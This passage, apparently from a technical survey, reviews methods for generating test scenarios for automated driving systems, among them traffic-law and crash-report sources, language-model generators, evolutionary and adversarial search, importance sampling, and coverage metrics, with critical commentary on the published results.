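Deng and colleagues then ran four driving systems from the research of the time through the scenarios:

| System | Collisions | Timeouts | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 112 | 27 | 95 |
| MMFN | 70 | 23 | 119 |
| Auto | 14 | 45 | 104 |
| LAV | 2 | 70 | 69 |

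Auto had few collisions, partly because it received the true positions of other road users. LAV had even fewer, but it often slowed or stopped at junctions with nobody in front of it and then ran out of time. MMFN tended to drive into the roadside, probably because it mistook its own position for a junction. Its developers confirmed the problem. Autoware seemed to have trouble detecting stationary or slow vehicles and ran into them.

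These are high failure rates for scenarios based on a learner's handbook. TARGET had no comparison set, such as random traffic on the same maps, so it is unclear how much the handbook contributed. Systems this weak might have failed in almost any scenario. Stopping at a stop sign is also a routine task, not a corner case. Tests based on traffic law are good for checking that a system can do what every driver must do daily. To reach rare situations, a tester still has to vary the scenarios, as Sun and colleagues did, or find a source that describes rare ones.

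### From police reports to simulations

Crash records are one such source. In 2007 NHTSA published a pre-crash typology by Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, which sorts police-reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles in the United States into 37 types. It classifies each crash by what the vehicles were doing just before it and by the event that made it likely, rather than by the damage. For example, a car might have been approaching a vehicle stopped ahead or turning left across oncoming traffic at a junction.

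Each type is a functional scenario, as defined earlier. The typology also records how common each type is, so a tester can begin with the situations that lead to the most crashes. It leaves out almost all the unusual details of individual crashes, such as the sofa on the road that the first driver had stopped for.

Individual police reports keep more of that detail. In 2019 Gambi, Huynh and Fraser introduced AC3R (Automatic Crash Constructor from Crash Reports), which analyses a report's grammar and uses an ontology of crash terms to interpret its sentences. Suppose a report states that vehicle 1 was travelling north, failed to stop at a stop sign and struck the left side of vehicle 2, which was travelling west. The grammar shows which vehicle struck which, and the ontology links "struck" to an impact and "stop sign" to a junction. A program can then lay out two roads, draw two paths that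 meet in the middle, and adjust the speeds until the front of one car reaches the left side of the other.

To test a driving system, the tester puts it in charge of vehicle 2. If the system drives a little slower than the original driver, vehicle 1 will have gone by before vehicle 2 arrives, and the system passes without being tested. The tester therefore has to make vehicle 1 react to vehicle 2's progress, as in the Scenic program for the parked car. She also has to invent whatever the report omits, often including the speeds, so the result is a plausible crash of the same kind rather than an exact replay.

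Deng and colleagues tried to compare AC3R with TARGET on the Texas handbook, but AC3R could not be used because it needs input in a rigid format with details of every road user. Other tools start from different records, such as DeepCrashTest, which Sun and colleagues say rebuilds crashes from dashcam videos, and CRISCE, which Zhou and colleagues say works from sketches of the accident. More recent pipelines give a language model the crash report and a diagram of the road. Zhou and colleagues object to the whole approach because of its cost and lack of variety, since recorded crashes are few and many are very similar.

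### Crashes of human drivers

The main weakness of crash records as a source of tests is that nearly all describe crashes of human drivers. People crash because they are drunk, tired, looking at a phone or driving too fast, none of which applies to an automated system. The records contain little information about the weaknesses specific to automated systems.

The failures in TARGET's tests illustrate this. No police report would describe a driver steering into the roadside after mistaking it for a junction, unless the driver was severely impaired. LAV's repeated stops at empty junctions would never appear either, because they didn't lead to a crash. Autoware's collisions do fit the most common crash type in the typology, hitting a stopped vehicle. But people typically do this because they are following too closely or not watching the road, while Autoware apparently failed to detect the vehicle.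 A tester who recreated the human crashes might concentrate on short gaps and sudden braking, and could easily miss a failure that also occurs on a clear road with a stationary car in plain view.

Crash records also leave out dangerous situations that people handle well but an automated system might not. For example, drivers routinely understand a police officer's wave and give a wobbling cyclist more room.

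Crash records are still useful, because most other road users are human. A driver who runs a stop sign is as dangerous to a robotaxi as to anyone else. The records are therefore a better guide to what the other vehicles in a scenario should do than to where the ego vehicle will fail. Some researchers use crash knowledge this way to decide how adversarial traffic behaves.

### A language model as the expert

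Traffic law and crash records may not include the situation that makes a system fail, so a tester can also ask a language model to propose one. ChatScene, which Zhang, Xu and Li presented in 2024, is an early example. The model first describes a dangerous situation in words, then splits the description into parts such as the road layout, the other road user's behaviour and everyone's starting position. For each part, the program retrieves the most similar piece of Scenic code from a prepared library, then joins the pieces into a script for CARLA. Because the pieces already exist, the script is likely to run. The drawback is that the program matches an unusual idea to the nearest ordinary piece of code.

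Zhang, Xu and Li reported that ChatScene's scenarios produced collision rates 15% higher than those of earlier generators. They tested driving programs that had learned by trial and error in simulation, so the result shows how well ChatScene challenged research models of that time, not whether an expert would have found the situations surprising.

In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (October 2026) remove the human from the loop. They give a language model a written description of the ODD, and it designs tests, then uses the results to design more. The whole system runs on a laptop. They contrast it with earlier pipelines, which turn ODD descriptions into CARLA scenarios but may need a person to make adjustments.

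The system under test is not a car. It is a simulated robot in a circular room, which has to visit numbered tiles in the right order without hitting stationary obstacles. It learned to do this through 15 million training scenarios. Each test can have up to 20 tiles and 10 movable obstacles. The loop works like this:

1. The first model, Qwen3-Coder, reads descriptions of the room, the robot and the safety requirements, along with an instruction to produce edge cases. It writes four scenarios at a time as lists of coordinates.
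2. A second model, Nemotron 3, criticises each scenario, and the first model revises it. Ordinary software checks the format.
3. The robot attempts each scenario 50 times in the simulator.
4. If it succeeds in 45 attempts or fewer, has more than 24 collisions, or visits less than 75% of the tiles on average, the first model writes similar scenarios. Otherwise, it reads short descriptions of recent scenarios and has to come up with something different.

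Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these scenarios with two random sets of the same size, one with 1 to 10 obstacles and the other with 5 to 10. The robot completed 82.0% of its attempts in the first random set and 79.6% in the second. It succeeded less often and had more collisions in the model's scenarios.

### How much the model contributed

Hodge and colleagues conclude that the language model finds more critical scenarios than random generation. Their results support this, but the reason may be that the model usually chose 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum of each, while the random sets ranged over smaller numbers. A longer route with more obstacles would be harder wherever the obstacles were placed. There is some evidence of this in the random sets, where success fell by 2.4 percentage points when the minimum number of obstacles rose from one to five. A third random set, always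 with 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, would have shown whether the model's layouts were any better than random ones.

Some of the model's scenarios were also invalid because they contained more than 10 obstacles, despite an explicit limit in the instructions. A failure in one of these scenarios is therefore outside the ODD. Hodge and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend catching such errors with ordinary software instead of a longer prompt. The scenarios were realistic mostly because of knowledge the researchers had supplied. When they removed the written description of the room as a test, the model made obstacles larger than the permitted size, and when they removed the description of the robot, it put obstacles on the robot's starting point.

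The model's explanations were a poor guide to how difficult a scenario was. Hodge and colleagues list the three scenarios with the lowest reward (the robot's running score for tiles visited and obstacles avoided) and the one with the highest. The table gives shortened versions of the model's descriptions and totals over 50 attempts.

| Model's description | Reward | Collisions | Timeouts | Wrong tiles |
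|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense cluster near the start, revised to leave a clear corridor | −105.8 | 89 | 15 | 7 |
| Dense cluster near the start, original version | −42.9 | 144 | 2 | 5 |
| Fewer obstacles near the centre, to balance difficulty and learnability | −40.2 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Obstacles that block the most direct routes and require complex planning | 19.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot completed the last scenario every time, even though it sounds like the hardest. It failed 14 times in the third, which sounds like a training exercise. The first two scenarios support the model's prediction that a cluster near the start would cause trouble, but they are two versions of one idea. A loop designed to repeat its successes will inflate the number of failures in this way without adding many distinct ones.

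### New to whom?

Critics suspect that language models only repeat the familiar cases in their training text, and the agentic framework provides some evidence for this. Hodge and colleagues observe that small models tend to repeat a few themes, so they gave theirs a list of recent scenarios to avoid. Even with the list, the model covered less of the room than random placement did. It favoured the eight main compass directions and arranged obstacles in circles, lines, arcs and diamonds, much as a person drawing an obstacle course might. The researchers reply that narrow coverage is to be expected from a method that targets edge cases. They suggest using it alongside random generation and switching between models for more variety. Both suggestions are sensible, though Hodge and colleagues have not yet shown that a second model produces different scenarios.

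Road scenarios from language models can be just as familiar. The generator that Liu, Guo and colleagues tested on a closed road also uses a language model, and its scenarios include a hidden pedestrian and a speeding scooter, both of which a driving instructor could have suggested.

A case that other people know well can still be new to a development team, and it would then count as unknown under ISO 21448. A language model can supply a parameter that guide words and covering arrays cannot, such as a mattress on another car's roof, because many people have written about mattresses falling off cars. A team of camera engineers might learn a lot from a model trained on the complaints of cyclists, lorry drivers and snowplough operators, even if someone already knows about every case it lists.

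The studies so far don't measure whether a language model finds failures that experts would miss. In TARGET, students judged whether a scenario matched a given rule, not whether it was worth testing. Hodge and colleagues used no expert panel, and their comparison with random placement can't show whether the model suggests anything an engineer wouldn't. A better experiment would give the same ODD description to a language model and to a workshop of experts like Zhu's. The researchers would remove duplicates, ask other experts which of the remaining scenarios could really happen, and run those on the system under test. They would then count the failures that only the model's scenarios exposed as its contribution.

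## Automated search inside an expert's scenario

An expert who worries about a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van can specify a family of scenarios, such as a logical scenario or a Scenic program, and let an algorithm search for a member that the system under test fails. She doesn't need to guess the exact speed and moment that will cause a crash. The algorithm runs a few members, scores each run by how close it came to a failure, and uses the scores to choose what to run next. With a covering array, by contrast, the tester chooses every test before running the first one.

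Suppose a tester runs the motorway cut-in with gaps of 40, 30 and 20 metres, and the ego vehicle has 25, 15 and 6 metres to spare. The next run should use a gap below 20 metres. A person can choose the next run by hand when only one parameter varies, but not when thirty road users each have their own route, size and speed. Search also relies on near-failures lying next to failures, so finding an isolated failure, such as the earlier example that occurs only between 43 and 46 km/h, takes luck.

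### Where the expert still decides

Expert knowledge shapes four parts of an automated search: the space searched, the starting examples, the score, and the limits on what other road users may do.

In *BridgeGen*, Hao, Liu and colleagues (2023) defined the scenario space with an ontology that covers every layer of the PEGASUS scheme except digital information. An optimisation program then picks the values. They argue that earlier testers who used ontologies covered the possibilities well but wasted effort, because they chose values by brute force or with combinatorial suites.

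The starting examples can be random members of the family, recorded traffic, or a failure already found, as with Scenic's `mutate` command. They matter most when the search is short, because the algorithm won't get far from where it began.

The score determines which failures the algorithm looks for. If it measures only the distance between vehicles, the algorithm will find near-collisions and little else.

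Limits keep the search away from impossible situations. CARLA treats its weather settings as independent, so an unconstrained search can produce heavy rain from a clear sky. In Hao and colleagues' ontology, heavy rain requires clouds, and strong wind rules out dense fog. But limits can also exclude real dangers. One of their example rules allows pedestrians to walk only on crossings, so a search under that rule will never produce a jaywalker.

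### Breeding road users in scenoRITA

Evolutionary search works like animal breeding. It keeps the candidates that score best, mixes their characteristics, adds some random changes, and repeats the process. *SCENORITA* (Huai, Almanee and colleagues, 2023) applied it to Apollo in six steps.

1. The program reads a map and picks random starting points and destinations for the ego vehicle and 10 to 30 other road users. It describes each road user with nine "genes": an identity number, starting point, destination, length, width, height, speed, type (vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian), and whether it moves at all. Thirty such scenarios make up a generation.
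2. Apollo drives through each scenario for up to 30 seconds. It receives the true positions of the other road users, so the test covers prediction and planning but not perception.
3. Each road user gets five scores. One is its smallest distance from the ego vehicle. The others are how close the ego vehicle came to breaking the speed limit, how long it straddled a lane marking, how fast it accelerated and how hard it braked.
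4. The program ranks the road users. One beats another if it is at least as good on all five scores and better on at least one. Between equals, the program prefers the one whose scores differ more from its neighbours'.
5. The winners breed. Two road users in the same scenario swap a stretch of genes, so a lorry might take over a cyclist's destination. Random changes alter single genes or add and remove road users. If the result is a pedestrian moving at 50 km/h, the program draws a new speed from the permitted range.
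6. After 12 hours, a clustering program merges violations that look alike.

ScenoRITA's main innovation is its finer encoding. Earlier tools bred whole scenarios and treated each road user as a single gene, so breeding could move a road user from one scenario to another but could not create a new road user.

The scoring is cruder than the encoding because four of the five formulas depend only on what the ego vehicle did, so they give every road user in a run the same value. If Apollo brakes hard for a cyclist, these formulas give a parked van at the other end of the map the same score as the cyclist.

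Huai and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 on four maps of Californian streets, with five 12-hour runs on each. The clustering program reduced 5,617 violations to 1,146.

| Violation | What counts | Number after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Contact, with some exceptions | 62 |
| Speeding | More than 8 km/h over the limit | 208 |
| Unsafe lane change | More than 5 seconds on the lane marking | 565 |
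| Fast acceleration | More than 4 m/s² | 71 |
| Hard braking | More than 4 m/s² | 240 |

Almost half of the violations are slow lane changes, and about one in twenty is a collision. Violations were merged only within each run, and the totals are sums over all twenty runs, so one fault may be counted several times.

In one collision the search found, Apollo was driving at 30 km/h, 7 metres behind a vehicle doing 12 km/h in the same lane. Apollo's prediction software wrongly predicted that the vehicle would leave the road to the left, so the planning software kept Apollo's speed constant and Apollo hit the vehicle from behind. Huai and colleagues calculate that Apollo would have needed to brake at 4.9 m/s², but that is the rate for stopping completely within 7 metres. Slowing to the other vehicle's speed would have taken only about 1.8 m/s², which is gentle braking, so the error was worse than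 they suggest. The search also found places where Apollo stopped and never set off again because of a mistake in the map. Apollo's developers accepted a correction.

The comparison with rival tools is less convincing. On the San Francisco map, scenoRITA found 431 violations and AV-Fuzzer found 7, but AV-Fuzzer tested only one straight lane. On the smallest map, scenoRITA found 305 and AutoFuzz found 37, but AutoFuzz could run for only about an hour at a time, and the two found violations at roughly the same rate per hour. Huai and colleagues also did not test random scenarios with the same maps and genes, which would have shown how much the breeding contributed. In the search for traffic violations described earlier, random changes did nearly as well as the guided search.

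### Reckless drivers and repeated crashes

A score based on distance rewards any road user that gets close to the ego vehicle, and the easiest way to get close is to drive into it. Huai and colleagues examined a 12-hour run of AV-Fuzzer and found 190 collisions in 570 scenarios. Another vehicle ran into the back of the ego vehicle in 69 of them and changed lanes recklessly in the other 121. None revealed a fault in Apollo. AutoFuzz's only valid type of collision was similar. The ego vehicle stopped in a junction to give way, and the other car, which the program had set to travel in a straight line at constant speed, hit it.

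Testers can limit what other road users do. In scenoRITA, Huai and colleagues make vehicles follow their lanes in the direction of traffic and pedestrians move at 4.5 to 10.5 km/h. They also don't count a collision if the other vehicle hits the ego vehicle from behind or is on a lane marking at the time.

These rules remove most of the nonsense, but they also exclude some cases that matter. The speed range leaves out anyone who crosses the road slowly with a walking frame, and the lane rule leaves out wrong-way drivers. The exception for lane markings excuses Apollo even if the other car cuts in with plenty of room and Apollo fails to brake. The exception for rear-end collisions is less of a problem, because if Apollo stops for no reason and another car hits it, the hard braking still counts even though the collision doesn't.

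Repetition is a separate problem, because small changes to an easy crash usually cause the same crash again. In *A Survey on Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2022) observe that searches of this kind concentrate on a small set of scenarios. They suggest requiring diversity through a constraint or adding a term to the score that rewards entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability.

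A diversity score only helps if it measures the right kind of difference. ScenoRITA's preference for unusual scores in step 4 varies the scores, but not necessarily the causes of the failures. A search could find gentle, medium and violent braking that all result from misjudging the same cyclist. If the score compared map locations instead, the search could find the same planning fault at twenty junctions. The tester has to decide which differences matter, which requires knowledge of both the system and traffic.

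### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing lets other road users do almost anything, but it discourages absurd behaviour by penalising less likely actions more heavily. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 for a system that prevents mid-air collisions between aircraft, and Koren and colleagues applied it to a car at a pedestrian crossing in 2018.

The adversary is a program that learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning). At each time step *t*, it sees the state of the simulation *s_t* and chooses an action *a_t*, such as a change in a pedestrian's speed or an error in a sensor reading. The tester supplies a model *p* of how likely each action is in ordinary traffic. In its basic form, the total reward for a run is

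*R* = Σ log *p*(*a_t* | *s_t*) if the run ends in a failure,

*R* = Σ log *p*(*a_t* | *s_t*) − (*α* + *βd*) if it does not.

Here *d* is the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and the pedestrian. The penalty *α* is large enough that any failure earns a higher reward than any safe run. The term *βd* gives a near miss a higher reward than a wide one, so the adversary can learn before it causes its first crash. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely sequence of actions that ends in a failure earns the highest reward.

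The most likely failure may not be useful. Corso and colleagues reported in 2019 that the method tended to find crashes no car could have avoided, and to find the same types of failure repeatedly. They therefore added domain knowledge to the reward. One addition favoured failures in which the car itself had behaved improperly, as judged by responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of formulas from the company Mobileye for the distances a careful driver keeps. Another favoured failures that differed from earlier ones.

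The following invented example shows how such terms change the result. The bonus is 5 points if the car broke a driving rule.

| Failure | Probability | Basic reward | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps out 5 metres in front of the car | 1 in 1,000 | −6.9 | −6.9 |
| A pedestrian hesitates, and the car sets off too early | 1 in 10,000 | −9.2 | −4.2 |
| A brief sensor error hides a pedestrian, and the car ignores the gap in its data | 1 in 50,000 | −10.8 | −5.8 |

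With the basic reward, the adversary finds the first failure, from which the developers learn almost nothing. Adding the bonus leads it to the second. If the tester then deducts 3 points for any failure that resembles an earlier one, the second failure's score falls to −7.2 and the adversary moves on to the third, and the unavoidable crash scores highest only after that.

The size of the bonus matters, because with 2 points instead of 5 the unavoidable crash would still have come first. Adding 5 to the logarithm of a probability multiplies the probability by about 148, so the tester is in effect treating failures that are the car's fault as 148 times more likely than they are. This is a reasonable way to direct a search, but the failure it finds is no longer the most likely one.

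### Importance sampling

A search can find failures without showing how often they would happen on the road. If half of the scenarios an adversary chooses end in a crash, that figure mostly reflects how good the adversary is at finding crashes. Importance sampling corrects for this bias in the tests to estimate the real failure rate.

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of scenario *x* in real traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the tests. The tester draws *N* scenarios from *q*, runs them, and calculates

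*F̂* = (1/*N*) Σ [*x_i* fails] × *p*(*x_i*)/*q*(*x_i*).

The bracket is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If a scenario appears 5,000 times more often in the tests than in real traffic, each failure in it counts as 1/5,000 of a failure.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 cut-ins is aggressive, and that the system fails in 20% of aggressive cut-ins and never in ordinary ones. The true failure rate is 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.00002, or one in 50,000. A thousand cut-ins drawn from real traffic would probably include no aggressive ones. The tester therefore makes half of the 1,000 tests aggressive, and about 100 of those 500 fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00002, which matches the true rate. Its standard error is about 9.5% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 5.6 million runs to be as precise.

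That saving depends on the tester knowing where the failures are. Suppose the system also fails in 1 in 10,000 ordinary cut-ins, for an unrelated reason. The true rate is then 0.00012, six times higher. There is a 95% chance that this second failure doesn't occur in any of the 500 ordinary runs, in which case the estimate stays near 0.00002. If it occurs once, it has a weight of about 2, and the estimate jumps to 0.002, about 17 times too high. Over many repetitions the estimates average out to the true rate, but a tester usually runs the method only once. If *q* excludes a scenario, failures in it never enter the estimate.

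The result also depends on *p*. If aggressive cut-ins are really ten times as common as in the tester's data, the estimate is ten times too low, however many tests she runs.

Longer drives are harder because a few minutes of motorway traffic involve thousands of small decisions by other drivers, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all of them. If the adversary alters many decisions, the weights vary so widely that one run can dominate the average. Feng, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan addressed this in *Nature* in 2023 with dense reinforcement learning. Their virtual drivers behaved normally most of the time, and a neural network changed the odds of a dangerous manoeuvre only at critical moments. To train the network, they cut the uneventful stretches out of the simulated drives and joined the critical moments together. Otherwise, the few informative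 moments would have had little effect on the training.

The method reportedly estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulated driving, and it was demonstrated on test tracks with a real car surrounded by virtual traffic. The estimate settles sooner, but its accuracy still depends on how well the virtual drivers represent real ones, especially in the moments before a crash, which recordings rarely include.

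### One attacker and its helpers

Two papers from May 2026 use expert knowledge to make the adversary more selective. One plans the collision in advance, and the other limits how hard the collision can be to avoid.

If three attacking vehicles all hit the ego vehicle, it is difficult to say what went wrong. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *KG-ASG*. They built a knowledge base of collision types from sources such as the NHTSA pre-crash typology, and used it to train a small language model on 1,500 examples. Given a recorded traffic scene, the model picks a type of collision, one vehicle to cause it, and up to two others to block the ego vehicle's escape. A separate program then generates 32 possible paths for an attacking vehicle and chooses among them according to the model's plan. Rules reject paths that leave the road, run a red light or need impossible acceleration,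 and forbid the blocking vehicles from touching the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle escapes, the program revises the attack up to five times.

Wang and colleagues tested KG-ASG on real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and rebuilt in a simulator, and it produced the intended collision in 92.6% of them. Of the seven rival methods they compared it with, CAT reached 91.4%, SAGE 76.2% and a simple rule-based attack 100%. Wang and colleagues took the rivals' figures from other papers, so small differences mean little. The ego vehicle in this test followed a fixed path and could not react, so the figures measure how well each method can hit a moving target. When a learned driving program controlled the ego vehicle, KG-ASG's rate fell to 39.0%. This was higher than the rates for CAT (30.3%) and SAGE (28.4%) but lower than that for the rule-based attack (65.6%), which often broke traffic rules.

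Three other controllers that could brake or steer crashed in 39–47% of scenes on the first attempt and in 52–55% after up to five revisions. Any five extra attempts would probably have produced some of that increase, and Wang and colleagues do not compare these revisions with random ones.

Wang and colleagues did test a version without the language model. It hit the ego vehicle slightly more often, in 93.0% of scenes, but more than one vehicle was involved in 43.6%, which never happened with the full method. They credit both the collision knowledge and the rule that only one vehicle may make contact. Their other results suggest that the rule was responsible for most of the improvement. A version that used the fully trained language model and its role assignments, but lacked the strict rule, produced a valid attack by the intended vehicle in only 68.8% of scenes, against 92.2% for the full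 method. They don't report testing the rule without the language model.

Of the final scenarios, 13% still violated the acceleration limit and 19% violated the sideways acceleration limit, even though Wang and colleagues describe these limits as hard filters.

### Crashes that a perfect driver could avoid

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, look for scenarios in which the system under test crashes even though the collision is physically avoidable. Their adversary learns from two signals. A neural network, trained during the search, predicts how likely the ego vehicle is to crash, and a formula adapted from RSS measures whether braking or swerving could still prevent the crash. The adversary is trained to raise the predicted risk while keeping the RSS-based measure above a threshold. Whenever a collision is about to become unavoidable, the training rewards only moves that make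 it easier to avoid. Ruan and colleagues vary the threshold during training so that the adversary doesn't settle on one extreme manoeuvre.

Ruan and colleagues define "avoidable" broadly. They removed the reaction time that the usual RSS formulas allow for and assumed maximum braking. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 8 m/s² needs 12 metres to stop if it reacts instantly, or 26 metres if it takes a second to respond. A stationary car that appears 15 metres ahead therefore counts as avoidable, although few real systems would stop in time.

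They compared ScenePilot with seven other generators on SafeBench, a set of eight traffic situations in CARLA. Averaged over three driving programs, ScenePilot's scenarios caused a collision in 89.3% of runs, compared with 83.1% for ChatScene, the best of the others, and 82.0% for the generator that Liu, Guo and colleagues tried on a closed road. However, these driving programs were easy to make crash because they could not detect a car coming from the side. Each received only four numbers: the distance to the next point on its route, its speed, its rate of turn, and whether there was a vehicle in front.

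More capable systems did much better. Ruan and colleagues used ScenePilot to generate 100 left turns across oncoming traffic and tested several other driving programs on them. TransFuser, which drives from camera and lidar data, crashed in 16%, and CARLA's autopilot crashed in 11%. In scenarios from KING, an older generator, TransFuser crashed in 4% and the autopilot in 9%. ScenePilot caused more crashes in both systems, but the difference for the autopilot was only two percentage points.

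The researchers also tested each signal alone. The table gives the share of runs with a collision.

| Situation | Risk signal only | Physical signal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car runs a red light | 37% | 75% | 93% |
| Right turn | 12% | 74% | 91% |

It seems odd that removing a limit on the adversary would lead to fewer crashes. This is probably because the version with only the risk signal had a different limit, which kept the predicted risk below its maximum and so steered the adversary away from certain crashes. The table is good evidence that the two signals work better together than either does alone. To measure what the physical knowledge adds, Ruan and colleagues would have to let the adversary maximise risk with no physical limit, then count how many of the extra crashes a driver could have avoided.

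## Expert guidance against coverage

A search can find failures only inside the family of scenarios that an expert has specified. A tester who runs 100,000 motorway cut-ins learns nothing about level crossings. She could move some of those runs elsewhere, but if the expert chose well, each run she moves is less likely to find a failure. Testers who favour expert guidance keep most of their runs inside the family, while those who favour coverage spread them out and want to know what share of all possible situations the tests have reached.

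### What a coverage figure counts

A coverage figure is a fraction, and the tester has to decide what the denominator is. Four choices are common.

| Kind of coverage | What the tester counts | What 100% can leave untested |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Values that occur in at least one test | Nearly all combinations of values |
| Combination | Pairs, triples or larger sets of values | Larger sets than those counted; values between the steps |
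| Situation | Arrangements of roads, road users and surroundings | What the road users do after the start |
| ODD | Conditions in the description of the operational design domain | Conditions missing from the description; most combinations |

Parameter coverage is easy to achieve. The night-time pedestrian scenario described earlier has ten parameters with four values each, or 40 values in total. Each test uses ten of them, so four tests can reach 100% coverage while trying only four of the more than one million possible combinations.

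Covering arrays achieve combination coverage, which has the gaps described earlier. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues describe a way to find some of the failures that fall between the tested values. Testers build the array from intervals instead of single values, then draw a random value from each interval.

Rob Alexander and colleagues at the University of York proposed situation coverage in 2015. Proma and Alexander (2023) repeat an example from that proposal in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*. If a map contains 15 junction shapes, and the ego vehicle must meet a car, a bicycle, a lorry and a pedestrian at each, the tester needs 15 × 4 = 60 tests. The cyclist could ride slowly and in a straight line in all 15 bicycle tests. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) defines a situation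 as the arrangement before the simulation begins, so under that definition a cyclist who swerves during a test does not raise the coverage score.

The York group argues for counting situations because testers can't tell from a system's code what its designers overlooked. In their example, a courier robot meets two people carrying a large sheet of glass down a corridor. The robot detects the people, treats the space between them as empty and drives into the glass. A tester who exercised every part of the robot's software might never stage this, because no part of the software deals with glass. But situation coverage would lead her to stage it only if somebody had included the glass in the list of situations to test.

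Coverage of the operational design domain (ODD) applies to collections of recordings as well as to tests. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) ask whether scenarios collected from driving data cover all relevant aspects of the ODD. If the ODD includes rain, darkness and roundabouts, a tester can cover all three without testing a roundabout in the rain at night.

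All four denominators are lists that people wrote, so a coverage figure also depends on expert knowledge. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, point out that people can always think of another type of scenario, and that a single new object, such as a kangaroo, may cause a system problems. They conclude that testers need a criterion for when to stop.

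### Estimating what nobody has seen

Two formulas from probability theory help with that decision. Both treat traffic as a stream of encounters, each of some type, such as a cut-in or an emergency stop.

The coupon-collector formula gives the average number of encounters needed to see every type at least once. (The name comes from people who collect a set of coupons from cereal packets.) Suppose there are *N* equally common types. Once the tester has seen *i* of them, the chance that the next encounter is new is (*N* − *i*)/*N*, so she waits *N*/(*N* − *i*) encounters on average. Adding up the waits gives

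*N* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*).

For 100 types, this is 100 × 5.187, or about 519 encounters. On average, the first 50 types take only 69 of these, while the last type alone takes 100. The tester needs about 760 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing all 100 types.

Real types are not equally common. If one makes up a millionth of all encounters, the tester needs a million encounters on average just to see it once. The count also depends on how finely she divides traffic. If she splits each of the 100 types in two, she needs about 1,176 encounters. Broad categories such as "a vehicle changes lane" therefore make a dataset look complete sooner. She also has to know *N* in advance, although that is most of what she wanted to find out.

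The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised for wartime codebreaking, doesn't need *N*. If *n*₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once in *n* encounters, the chance that the next encounter belongs to an unseen type is about

*n*₁/*n*.

If a fleet has recorded 1,000 encounters and 20 types have occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is 20/1,000, or 2%. Each of the 20 encounters of those types would have been new to someone who had seen the other 999. That is 2% of the recorded encounters, and the next one has roughly the same chance of being new.

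This improves on a checklist because it estimates how much the list is missing. Somebody still has to recognise an unfamiliar encounter as a new type, but they don't have to think of it beforehand. The estimate does not show whether the unseen 2% is one type or 5,000, or whether any of it is dangerous. It also assumes that the next encounter comes from the same traffic as the earlier ones, so an estimate based on summer driving in Phoenix is of little use for winter driving in Oslo.

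The estimate is too coarse for rare failures. Its smallest value above zero is 1/*n*, so 1,000 encounters are too few to distinguish an unseen share of one in 10,000 from one in a million. A type that makes up one encounter in 10,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 encounters, in which case it doesn't affect the estimate. Developers can use the formula to decide when they have recorded enough ordinary traffic, but they need many millions of encounters before they can use it for dangers that occur once in a million.

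### The trade-off, premise by premise

The case for expert guidance rests on four premises, which are easier to judge with numbers attached. The numbers are invented.

1. The tester can't run everything. She has 100,000 tests.
2. Failures are rare. If she draws scenarios at random from ordinary traffic, one in a million ends in a failure.
3. Failures cluster, and an expert knows roughly where. The expert's family of scenarios makes up 1% of traffic but contains 80% of the failures.
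4. A test inside the family can't find a failure outside it.

Out of every million scenarios in traffic, 10,000 belong to the family, and they contain 0.8 failures on average. The failure rate within the family is therefore 80 per million, which is 80 times the rate in traffic as a whole. The other 990,000 scenarios contain 0.2 failures on average.

| Plan for 100,000 tests | Expected failures inside the family | Expected failures outside |
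|---|---|---|
| All from ordinary traffic | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| All inside the family | 8 | 0 |
| 90,000 inside, 10,000 from ordinary traffic | 7.2 | 0.002 |

The third plan is expected to find almost none of the other 20% of failures. The tester gives up an expected 0.8 failures for a 1 in 500 chance of finding one outside the expert-specified scenarios.

Supporters of expert guidance conclude that unrestricted sampling wastes a small budget. Supporters of coverage reply that the second plan never finds the remaining 20%, no matter how many tests she runs. If the developers fix everything she reports, the failure rate in traffic falls from 1 to 0.2 per million and stays there, even though every test passes. Both conclusions follow from the same table, so the two sides must disagree about the premises.

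The third premise is the weakest, because in practice nobody knows that the share is 80%. From eight failures in 100,000 runs, the tester estimates that the family contributes about 0.8 failures per million scenarios in traffic. If the rest of traffic contributes 0.2, the expert's family accounts for 80% of all failures, but if the rest contributes 9.2, the family accounts for 8%. Her results would be the same in both cases. To find out which is true, she has to collect failures from a source that the expert did not choose, such as reports from public roads, and count how many belong to the family.

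The fourth premise is true of failures but not always of faults. Suppose a tracking program drops any object that is out of sight for more than two seconds. A tester might discover this fault with a pedestrian behind a van, and fixing it would also help with a cyclist behind a bus, a scenario that nobody had included. Guided tests can therefore reduce the failure rate outside the family, but they can't measure the reduction.

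Cheaper simulation weakens the first premise. Having a 95% chance of finding at least one failure outside the family takes about 15 million random scenarios. At a minute each, 1,000 simulators running in parallel would finish in just over ten days, which a large developer could afford. But a simulator's random traffic contains only what its programmers put there, so random testing can find only failures that arise from elements they thought of.

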